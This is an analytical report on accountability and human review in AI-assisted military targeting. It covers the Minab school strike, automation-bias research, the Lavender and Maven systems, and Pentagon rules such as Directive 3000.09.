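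Senior American leaders said they accepted responsibility but faced few consequences. The main exception is the two-star general disciplined over Kunduz. This record only weakly supports the view that commanders answer for an attack regardless of what the software missed. The principle is well established, but other commanders decide what consequences to impose.

Many people made errors at Kunduz, and the military disciplined 16 of them. An institution can therefore judge each person individually even when many contributed to a failure. After the Kabul strike, Said gave the clearest official statement of the view that no one can fairly be blamed, calling it "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". The Kabul strike team may have deserved more leniency because they expected an imminent attack, but the crew at Kunduz were also under pressure and had come under fire.

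Payments depended heavily on who the victims were. The $4.5 million for Belgrade averages $150,000 per person killed or wounded, 25 times what a family received for a death at Kunduz. China could suspend military talks and negotiate over damage to American consulates, but Ahmadi's relatives had no government able to press their claim. The Israeli resignations may have a similar explanation, since the people the army failed to protect were its own citizens. Equipment failures contributed at Kunduz, but the measures Central Command announced all concerned its own personnel and procedures, not its suppliers.

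Four cases cannot establish whether automation makes punishment less likely. The three American strikes involved databases, sensors and drones, but no known use of machine learning to choose the target, and the number of people disciplined still ranged from none to 16. In Israel, where critics blame technology most, the most senior officers left. These cases support Heller's argument that human warfare already leaves many deaths for which no one answers. Automation could still make it harder to blame individuals in future. Investigators of the Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul strikes could ask the people who had interpreted the evidence what they saw and why they believed it, which may not be possible when software does the interpreting.

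## Whether human reviewers catch what the software misses

Experiments since the 1990s have found that people using an automated aid often overlook problems it has not flagged. Yet all sides in the argument over Minab rely on human review, including Central Command, Anthropic and the many critics of military AI who want more human control.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a building that the software has mislabelled as a barracks. In an omission error, a person misses something that the software did not flag. The Minab strike may have involved both. Staff acted on a wrong description, and those who expected Maven to flag old intelligence may have assumed the record was sound because Maven had not flagged it.

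Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test of omission errors in 1999. They had 80 students fly a simple simulator, steering with a joystick, watching four gauges and pressing a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six.

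Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%, according to Aviation Today (2000). *Automation*, Skitka's fuller report to NASA, adds that students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions even though their instruments contradicted them. The aid still improved overall performance, with students who had it responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. A command that measured only average accuracy would therefore see an improvement and could overlook the new errors that came with the aid.

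The students who used the aid guessed that it announced only about 81% of the events, when it actually announced 94%. Too much faith in the aid therefore does not fully explain why they failed to check it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Adding a second reviewer did not help Skitka's students catch unannounced events. The 48 pairs missed as many as the 48 students working alone. Telling students that they had to verify each instruction did not help either, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. American agencies that vet targets have an advantage over Skitka's pairs because they draw on different sources instead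 of watching the same screen, but they lose that advantage if they all start from the same database entry.

Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which trained pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of a fire, none of which was present, yet nearly all of them shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire. Officers' own accounts of how they use a system may therefore be unreliable.

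Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They attributed much of the problem to attention, because people with several tasks watch the automated one less when it seems to need them least. Their conclusion about training matches Skitka's results for omission errors, but it is a little too sweeping for commission errors, which her training did reduce.

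Alberdi et al. object that the word "over-reliance" can hide the real causes and lead organisations to rely too much on training. Reviewers are often right to look less closely at something that a good program has not flagged. Suppose ten of 1,000 records are wrong and a program flags nine of them. Only one wrong record remains among the roughly 990 it did not flag, so a reviewer has good reason to worry less about those. If the program never checks the records, all ten errors remain and the reviewer's confidence is unfounded. The reviewer's mistake then starts with a false belief about what the software does, which a general warning to be vigilant will not correct.

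### Tests on cadets and the public

How students behave in a simulator is weak evidence of how officers behave, so recent experiments have used military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

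People with very little background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to defer to it. Half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and these figures show only indirectly how often the advice misled people.

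Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including trials in which the advice was right. The public did so in 9.0%. When the advice in these rounds was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and scores in practice rounds.

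This is the most encouraging evidence for human review, and Kahn and colleagues cautiously attribute the difference to the cadets' training. They could not prove this because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the experimenters described the source of the advice as extensively tested. That is the right response to accurate information about testing, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. A supplier's assurances could mislead a well-trained officer in the same way.

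The experiment also could not measure omission errors, which matter most here, because every recommendation gave participants something to accept or reject. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. People who become better at resisting bad advice may not become better at noticing problems that no one has pointed out. Skitka's training, for example, reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

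Distrusting software can also lead to errors. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under great stress, rejected that identification. They also note that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote the procedures, not with the operator's psychology.

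### Language models and medical evidence

Medicine offers more evidence on how experts respond to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these scans wrong. A usable product would make far fewer errors, so the figures are a poor guide to how readers would perform in a hospital. They are not necessarily too pessimistic, though, because the frequent errors gave readers more chances to notice that the system was unreliable.

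Language models seem to cause similar problems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced model showed automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. Explaining the model's answer may not prevent this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This is a particular concern for intelligence work, where checking one sentence of a summary can mean going back through several classified sources.

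However, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors in real clinics had copied a chatbot's assessments. They could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. One possible reason is that the doctors met the patients and could ask their own questions. An officer reviewing a target usually cannot visit the building, and may see it only through the system that produced the recommendation.

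Reviewers' accuracy can also depend on how they receive the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing its leading answers made people much more accurate when it was right but did not meaningfully help them when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Researchers did not find this pattern when they split a question into smaller parts and people answered those without seeing the model's answers. A target reviewer could similarly describe a building, count its entrances and check whether a wall separates it from the base before seeing its label in the database.

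### Why rare errors escape, and why haste makes it worse

Most targets on a well-kept list match their records, which makes the exceptions hard to find. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed about 7% of them when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner. A target reviewer may approve hundreds of correct records before meeting a wrong one, and by then checking will have come to seem unnecessary.

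Reviewers also seldom learn of the errors they miss. If a missile destroys a misidentified warehouse at night and no one dies, the people who approved the strike may never hear that the record was wrong. About one in every 17 events that Skitka's students encountered was unannounced, and reviewers probably encounter buildings that have changed use far less often than that.

Even a fairly good reviewer leaves errors behind when the list is long. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong and a reviewer catches 59% of the errors, the same share of events that students in Skitka's study noticed when their automated aid failed to announce them. About four wrong targets would remain. If a second reviewer had the same success rate and made independent mistakes, fewer than two would remain. But reviewers who share a screen, a deadline and assumptions tend to make the same mistakes.

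Time pressure makes a slow check hard to justify. One person spending 20 seconds on each target could review 1,000 targets, roughly the number struck on the first day of the war with Iran, in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the same review would take 21 people an eight-hour shift. A reviewer short of time will probably keep the steps that approval formally requires and skip those that rarely change the result, such as comparing a new image with an older one.

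Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described much the same behaviour. They said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure they cared more about finishing than about understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some had stopped checking deliberately, others without noticing at the time. Knowing that lives are at stake should make officers more careful, but the risk in any one record can still seem tiny, and a superior waiting for the list is a more immediate concern.

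### Review times for Lavender

Evidence from actual wars is scarcer and more disputed. The most cited case is Lavender, Israel's scoring system for suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in the magazine +972 in April 2024, relying on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. One officer said that reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

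Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report. If the reported error rate of about 10% held for all of them, the list would have included about 3,700 people by mistake. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

The Israeli army disputes this account. It told The Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives and that its information systems were only tools for analysts. The Conversation quotes it as saying that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army rejected "outright" the charge that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation,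 also think the first reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

Neither the army's reply nor the officers' accounts establish how reviewers worked in practice. Even if a rule requires an independent examination, tired officers with a long list can perform a much shorter one, and one officer's habit may not have been typical. Records of how long each review took and which files the reviewer opened would resolve much of the dispute, but the army has not released them.

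Even if the review took longer than 20 seconds, confirming that a person was a man, as reviewers reportedly did, would not reveal that he had little or no connection to a militant group. The reported errors were false alarms, so the Lavender case is better evidence of how people handle wrong recommendations than of whether they notice missing facts.

### The Chinese ship

In another case, officials caught the error in time. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported, citing four anonymous sources, that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year because of a flawed intelligence report. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an analyst had wrongly identified the cargo as components related to nuclear weapons. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese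 ship* (2026) reports that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess the intelligence, and that officials discovered the mistake only shortly before the planned operation.

People can therefore stop an operation based on an AI error, but several features of this case made that easier. The report made a definite and surprising claim that people could check. Boarding a nuclear power's ship is also rare and politically dangerous, so the plan probably drew attention from senior officials. Nothing about the Minab record was surprising, as it described one more military building on a list of more than 1,000.

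However, the false claim passed from the analyst to the forces preparing for the operation before anyone corrected it, which suggests that earlier checks had failed or that no one had made them. A single success also doesn't show how often review works, because no one can count the errors reviewers miss. The analyst remains responsible for the claim, and whoever allowed analysts to use the chatbot for this work should have to explain what checks they required.

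### When human control is meaningful

Meaningful human control requires that reviewers have enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. A person can approve every strike without having any of these. The table lists five practical conditions for such control, what each would have required at a site like Minab, and how an armed force could measure it.

| Condition | At a site like Minab | A possible measure |
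|---|---|---|
| Time | The reviewer can open a recent image and compare it with the record | Time spent on each target, compared with how long a proper check takes in trials |
| Independent information | The reviewer can see sources other than the database entry | Share of reviews in which someone opened a source that the software had not used |
| Understanding | The reviewer knows whether the software compares records with new images | A short test of what the system does not check |
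| Authority to refuse | The reviewer can take the building off the list until someone resolves a doubt | Number of refusals, and how often a superior overruled them without new evidence |
| No penalty for delay | Holding back a target does not count against the reviewer | Later appraisals and postings of reviewers who delayed targets |

Independent information is probably the most important of the five. More time would not have improved the check of the coordinates before the Belgrade bombing, because the check was circular. The rule against penalties is the easiest to neglect, because superiors notice when an officer delays a list, but an officer who approves a wrong record usually never hears about it.

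Some operations cannot meet all five conditions. A missile launcher may move before anyone finishes a ten-minute check, and the delay could get people on the attacker's own side killed. That is a reason to accept a quicker review for urgent targets, but not for fixed ones.

Meeting the conditions would still not guarantee that reviewers catch a miss. The students in Skitka's study had gauges that were always right, knew that the aid could fail and were free to ignore it, yet they missed 41% of the events the aid failed to report. The conditions are better understood as the minimum for fairly blaming a reviewer who misses something. An armed force can find out whether its review works only by testing it.

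One way to test reviewers is to plant errors. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine and count how many the screeners find. A military command could add false records to training target lists, or to real ones if it had a reliable way to remove them before an attack. Some of these records should contain a visible contradiction that the software doesn't flag, such as a playground at a supposed barracks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends measuring both how often people catch an AI's errors and how often they leave its correct output alone. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected every target would get a perfect score. Planted errors might also improve reviewers' performance, since people who occasionally find something have more reason to keep looking.

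Counting clicks or comments would be a poor way to measure how carefully officers review the software's output. A log could show that an officer opened six windows even if the officer never compared them. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described staying active in an exchange with an AI without thinking about its content.

### Tracking and tracing

The five conditions concern the individual reviewer. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more broadly, for autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to whole systems of people and machines, and set two conditions for meaningful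 human control.

Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. For example, American officers have a reason not to bomb schools. A targeting process tracks that reason if it stops treating a building as a target because the building has become a school. Having a person press the final button is not enough, because that person may not know that the building is now a school.

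Testers could measure how well the process tracks changes by taking a sample of correct records, adding evidence that some of the buildings have become schools or clinics, and running the entire process, including the human reviewers. They would then calculate the share of changed buildings that come off the target list. Testers should put the evidence in different places, such as a new satellite image, a public website or a note in an unconnected tool, because a process may respond to one and not another. The Minab school was in effect an unplanned test of this kind, since it stayed on the target list for years after the building had visibly changed.

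The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what its effects may be, and to understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An armed force could test this before an operation by naming the people concerned and asking each one what the software checks, what it is likely to miss and which decisions they will answer for. Testers would then compare the answers with the system's settings. Central Command staff who wrongly expected Maven to flag old records would have failed this test.

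One condition can be met without the other. The senior officers who reportedly bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike may have understood enough to satisfy the tracing condition, even though the overall process failed to track the most important fact about the building. If so, they could fairly be blamed for accepting the risk, even though the military lacked meaningful control over the outcome.

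An institution could try to meet the tracing condition only on paper, by training one officer to describe the system's faults and having that officer sign for every strike. The officer would then be the kind of scapegoat that Elish calls a moral crumple zone. To prevent this, the named person should also have the power to change how the system works or to stop its use. For a database that has gone unchecked for years, that person is likely to rank well above the officer at the screen.

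## Whether more automated checking would prevent such failures

US Central Command responded to the Minab strike by giving more of the checking to software, because human reviewers overlook so much. A program can compare thousands of records with new satellite images and public websites in the time a person needs for a handful. Whether this would prevent another such strike depends on the program's data and on whether anyone acts on its results. Commanders had bypassed automated warnings before Minab.

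### What changed in Maven after the strike

According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a news summary of 22 September 2026 that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command has worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven on dozens of changes to the software. Besides rechecking the intelligence behind a target and flagging contradictions, Maven can now help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

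Erfan quotes Palantir saying that the new feature looks for errors "that human review missed". This suggests that people review a target first and the software checks it afterwards. If so, reviewers form their own view before they see the software's result, which should reduce automation bias. But they may also take less care because they know another check will follow.

Maven still does not remove a target by itself, and it cannot correct outdated entries in the official databases. If it flags a clinic that the database lists as a barracks, a planner can drop the building from that night's targets, but its database entry will remain wrong. Another command could later select the same building using a tool without Maven's checks. The correction would stay in Maven, much as the analyst's 2019 note stayed in an unconnected tool.

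If Maven were allowed to rewrite the records, a single mistake by the software could spread to every tool that uses them. It would be safer for Maven to draft a change request automatically and keep its warning attached to the target until the organisation that owns the record replies. Someone must also have a duty to reply, because warnings from software need a formal review procedure as much as an analyst's doubts do.

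### What software could have found at Minab

The case for automation is strong at Minab because the evidence was visible. Newser, summarising interviews by Semafor, reports that analysts either overlooked the school or never entered it in the databases, and missed changes in satellite images of the compound. A program could have checked every fixed target on the list for such changes without tiring. It would have had many old records to check, and not only for Iran. According to The Decoder, some of the target data that American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

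An image-comparison program lines up an old and a new photograph of the same ground, measures how much each small area differs, and flags any difference above a set threshold. Changes in shadows, season and camera angle also produce differences, so a low threshold raises many false alarms.

A simple comparison of older and newer images could still have missed the school. The images that reviewers reportedly used dated from about 2019, and the playground markings were already visible in 2018. A program comparing a 2019 image with one from 2026 would have found a school in both and might have reported no significant change. It would have needed an image from before the conversion, or it would have had to check whether the building in the newest image matched the description in the record. A painted sports field and three public entrances don't match a naval building, regardless of when they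 were added.

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. This would probably have flagged the school in Minab, which had what Just Security calls a "years-long online presence". It would work less well for a village clinic with no website or a warehouse that families moved into last month. An enemy could also list a weapons depot as a school. A public listing should therefore lead to a closer look at the target, but neither its presence nor its absence should settle what the building is.

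### The argument over data fusion

Supporters of data fusion, which merges many sources into one display, can cite the 2019 note. If Maven had been able to search the tool that held it, the note could have appeared beside the official entry, and the planners would have seen the contradiction without needing a new satellite image or a better model.

Fusion can make one source look like several. A map label, a target folder and a written summary may all describe a building as a naval base because all three come from the same database entry. An officer who sees them together may mistake their agreement for confirmation. The check of the coordinates before the Belgrade bombing was circular in the same way. Croxton reports that Maven has also replaced at least half a dozen older analysis systems. This closes gaps between them, but if those systems used different data or methods, it may also remove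 cases where two of them would have disagreed.

Much depends on how the software handles conflicting sources. If it always ranks the official entry above an analyst's note, it could hide the note even after someone has connected the two systems. It should show both, with the date and origin of each, and leave the conflict open until a person resolves it. Copies of the same entry should count as one source.

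Fusion also cannot overcome restrictions on who may see the data. Connecting two databases in Maven will not help an analyst who lacks permission to open one of them. Cohen reports that the Pentagon and Central Command have increasingly used powers meant for highly sensitive information to withhold even basic planning details that the service branches used to share. An official told Cohen that this stops the branches from making up for one another's weaknesses.

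### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a command has a list of 1,000 targets, and ten are wrong because the buildings have become schools, clinics or homes. A program compares each record with the newest satellite image in the military's files. It catches eight of the errors and misses the other two because their images predate the change. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 correct targets, or about 50. Reviewers therefore receive about 58 flags, which take about 14 hours to examine at 15 minutes each.

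The command can then add a second program that also catches 80% of errors. If this program searches public sources, and its misses are unrelated to those of the image check, it will catch an average of 1.6 of the two remaining errors and leave 0.4. If it uses the same old images, it will probably miss the same two buildings.

| Checks used | Wrong targets left, on average | Flags to review | Review time |
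|---|---|---|---|
| Image check alone | 2 | About 58 | About 14 hours |
| Image check and a second program using the same images | Still 2, if it fails on the same buildings | At least 58 | At least 14 hours |
| Image check and an independent search of public sources | 0.4 | About 106 | About 27 hours |

The expected number of errors left after two checks is the number the first check missed, multiplied by the chance that the second will miss them too. If each check catches 80% of errors, that chance is 20% when the checks are independent and approaches 100% when they share the same blind spot. Real checks will usually fall somewhere in between, so a supplier's figure of 80% for each check isn't enough to predict how well the pair will work. Even if the checks are independent, when the first misses two errors there is a 36% chance that the second will miss at least one of them.

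Review time matters just as much. Only eight of the 58 flags from the image check are real, about one in seven, so reviewers will spend most of their time confirming that the record was right. If a deadline leaves three hours instead of 14, they have about three minutes per flag. If they then mistakenly dismiss half of the real warnings, six wrong targets remain on the list. The rushed review would miss more wrong targets than a second program could catch.

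The same arithmetic also supports automation. Reviewing all 1,000 targets for 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, and the image check saves more than nine-tenths of that work. Two people could examine its flags in a day. A command with weeks to prepare a list of fixed targets has time for both this and the independent search.

### Warnings that people can override

Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed a cruder automated check, which warned them about old data. *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, Harici's summary of CNN's reporting, adds that a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Neither the automatic warnings nor the human decision kept the school off the list.

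The new checks may be harder to dismiss because they can be specific. A warning that a record is ten years old applies to many targets and doesn't show what has changed, while a recent picture of a playground shows a likely error at one building, which an officer can check in minutes. The picture would also leave much less doubt about what that officer knew.

Staff working to a deadline can still ignore a specific warning if ignoring it is easy. The command could set the software to hold back any target with an unresolved warning, and require an officer who overrides the hold to record a reason. Urgent targets might need an exception, since a missile launcher can move while staff investigate, but a building that has stood in the same place for years does not need one.

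### Faster checking and more targets

Automation may also save time that commanders then use to attack more targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his planners had found AI could help them do hours or days of work in seconds, according to Defense One (2026). The same article argues that Maven lets the process move faster than people can validate its steps. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as saying armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory.

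CSIS describes the more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the war as ten times what was possible before Maven. If 1% of targets are wrong, a list of 100 contains one error and a list of 1,000 contains ten. An automated check that catches 80% of errors would reduce the ten to two, still twice as many as on the shorter list. It would have to catch 90% to keep the number of wrongly attacked buildings from growing. More civilians can therefore die even if the error rate falls.

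Automated checking may make reviewers less careful, but this risk is easy to overstate. In the worked example, suppose that unaided reviewers would have found six of the ten errors. If they stopped examining unflagged targets once the image check arrived, but handled its flags correctly, two errors would remain instead of four. Complacency does the most harm when the software does not test for a particular kind of error, such as a barracks that has become a clinic without visible change outside. Reviewers might have found that error through local knowledge, but would now have less reason to look.

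Automated checking can also detect more objects without helping people understand what they are. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three men home from work at an olive press, according to the survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat. Two of them died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had corrected the observers' miss, but the people in command still lacked the most important fact, which was who was in the vehicle.

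### What would show that the checks work

Bloomberg's source said Maven's new features had already caught some anomalies. This shows that the features can find errors, but not how many they miss or how much time reviewers spend on false alarms. Palantir and the Pentagon would need to measure both by testing the features on buildings whose use they have established independently.

A useful test would be to give the software only the information available on a past date and check whether it flags targets that later proved to be wrong. The test should include Minab, using data up to 27 February 2026, but passing that case alone would prove little because the developers had it in mind when they made the changes. Most of the test cases should be buildings the developers have never seen, including some whose outward appearance hardly changed. Testers should also run each check separately and count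 how often two of them miss the same building, to see whether a second check adds protection or merely repeats the first.

The military also needs to examine targets that the software did not flag. If staff re-examine 300 of them at random, without seeing the old description, and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is the rate on the unchecked list in the example. To show that the rate is below about 0.2%, they would need to check about 1,500 records and find no errors. At 15 minutes each, this would take one person about nine weeks, which is little work for a system that helps choose thousands of targets.

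Such tests would have to continue after the software enters service. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that testing only once no longer works for generative models, because they change constantly. It also reports that in May the Pentagon increased the number of companies supplying advanced models for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. An update could make a model better at summarising a target folder but worse at preserving a warning in it, so the tests should cover the whole path from the original record to the officer's screen.

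Results from actual wars would be the most persuasive evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The increase in strikes explains much of this rise but not all, since deaths per strike also rose, from about 0.4 to 0.5. The Trump administration had relaxed the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven's arrival, which may account for the rest. Maven's task there was also to detect objects, not to look for reasons to cancel an attack, so the figures provide little evidence about the new checks.

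The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders cannot make a better comparison. It could publish, without identifying any target, how many warnings the new checks raised, how often officers overrode them, and how many of the targets in those cases later proved to be civilian.

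## What the United States requires before such a system is used

Senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice before American forces can use them. Software that only suggests targets needs no such approval, although acting on its errors can kill just as many people. For such software, including Maven, the Pentagon relies on general principles, ordinary purchasing and testing rules, and the judgment of the command that uses it. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered faster adoption of military AI, while a Senate committee tried to write some of the existing safeguards into law.

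### The ethical principles and the plan to apply them

In February 2020, the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They cover the Department of Defense's AI in general, including software that is not part of a weapon. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, reprints them.

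Responsible use means that staff exercise appropriate care and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. Traceability requires relevant staff to understand the technology and be able to audit its methods and data sources. Reliability requires each system to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test it within those uses for as long as it is in service. Under the other two principles, the department should minimise unintended bias and build systems that people can switch off if they behave in unintended ways.

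Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. If they were wrong about what it checked, they lacked the understanding that traceability requires, and a clear written list of Maven's uses could have corrected them. The reliability principle has a gap, however, because if nobody listed detecting old records as one of Maven's uses, the system could have passed every test without anyone giving it an old record.

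The principles do not assign this work to anyone. The Pentagon tried to assign it in 2022 with its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which GAO describes in its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*. The pathway assigned each of 64 tasks, called "lines of effort", to a particular office or organisation. The Chief Digital and AI Officer writes guidance for the whole department. The armed services, defence agencies and other parts of the department carry it out, and must find the staff and money themselves. One of their first tasks was to appoint a lead official for responsible AI.

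This division of labour is sensible because a navy and a mapping agency use AI differently, but it works less well for a shared system. An officer at Central Command may use a platform that another office manages, with records that the DIA owns. Each organisation can have a lead official for responsible AI while none of those officials has to answer for whether the software, the data and the users' expectations fit together.

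### What Directive 3000.09 demands of autonomous weapons

The directive on autonomous weapons is much more specific about who decides. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define what level is appropriate.

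Most new autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A weapon needs new approvals if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment take it outside what the officials approved.

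At the second review, these officials must verify several things, including that:

- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including likely enemy countermeasures
- trained operators can understand the display and know how to switch functions on and off
- lawyers have completed a legal review
- someone is monitoring changes in the "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could cause failures.

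The last requirement comes closest to a rule about stale intelligence, because it addresses the risk that a working system will become dangerous when its data change. Testing also continues after the weapon enters service. When engineers change the software, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work, and the organisation that owns the weapon must watch for changes that call for further tests.

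Some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles, are exempt from the senior reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. Congress has asked to be told about such waivers. According to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, an enacted section covers these notifications and adds provisions on legal reviews.

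The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review process, as DefenseScoop notes, so outsiders cannot tell how strict it is. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having such a process, but called it an inadequate response to concerns about accountability.

### Why decision support largely falls outside the directive

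The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven does not release a weapon, so on the most natural reading it is exempt.

A lawyer could argue that a targeting platform connected to missile units is part of a weapon system. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. The definition includes weapon systems that point out possible targets to operators or rank the selected ones, and Maven reportedly does both. The Pentagon's dictionary also treats the equipment and services needed to operate a weapon as part of the weapon system. The argument becomes stronger as Maven moves from displaying information to recommending which unit should strike and with what munition.

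Even if that argument succeeded, Maven would not need the two senior approvals, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from them. But the directive's requirements for testing, training, legal review and auditable data would apply. When the system misses a fact, those requirements could be more useful than approval from an under secretary who has never seen the target list.

The directive's tests also concentrate on a different kind of failure, the "unintended engagement", in which force hits people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. The missiles at Minab apparently hit the building that planners had chosen. The strike could still count as unintended if the planners meant to hit a naval building and not a school, but testing whether a weapon reaches its chosen target will not reveal that somebody chose the wrong one.

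Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need only an update, but acknowledges that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Agreeing on a definition would help with drones, but would not by itself bring intelligence software under the directive.

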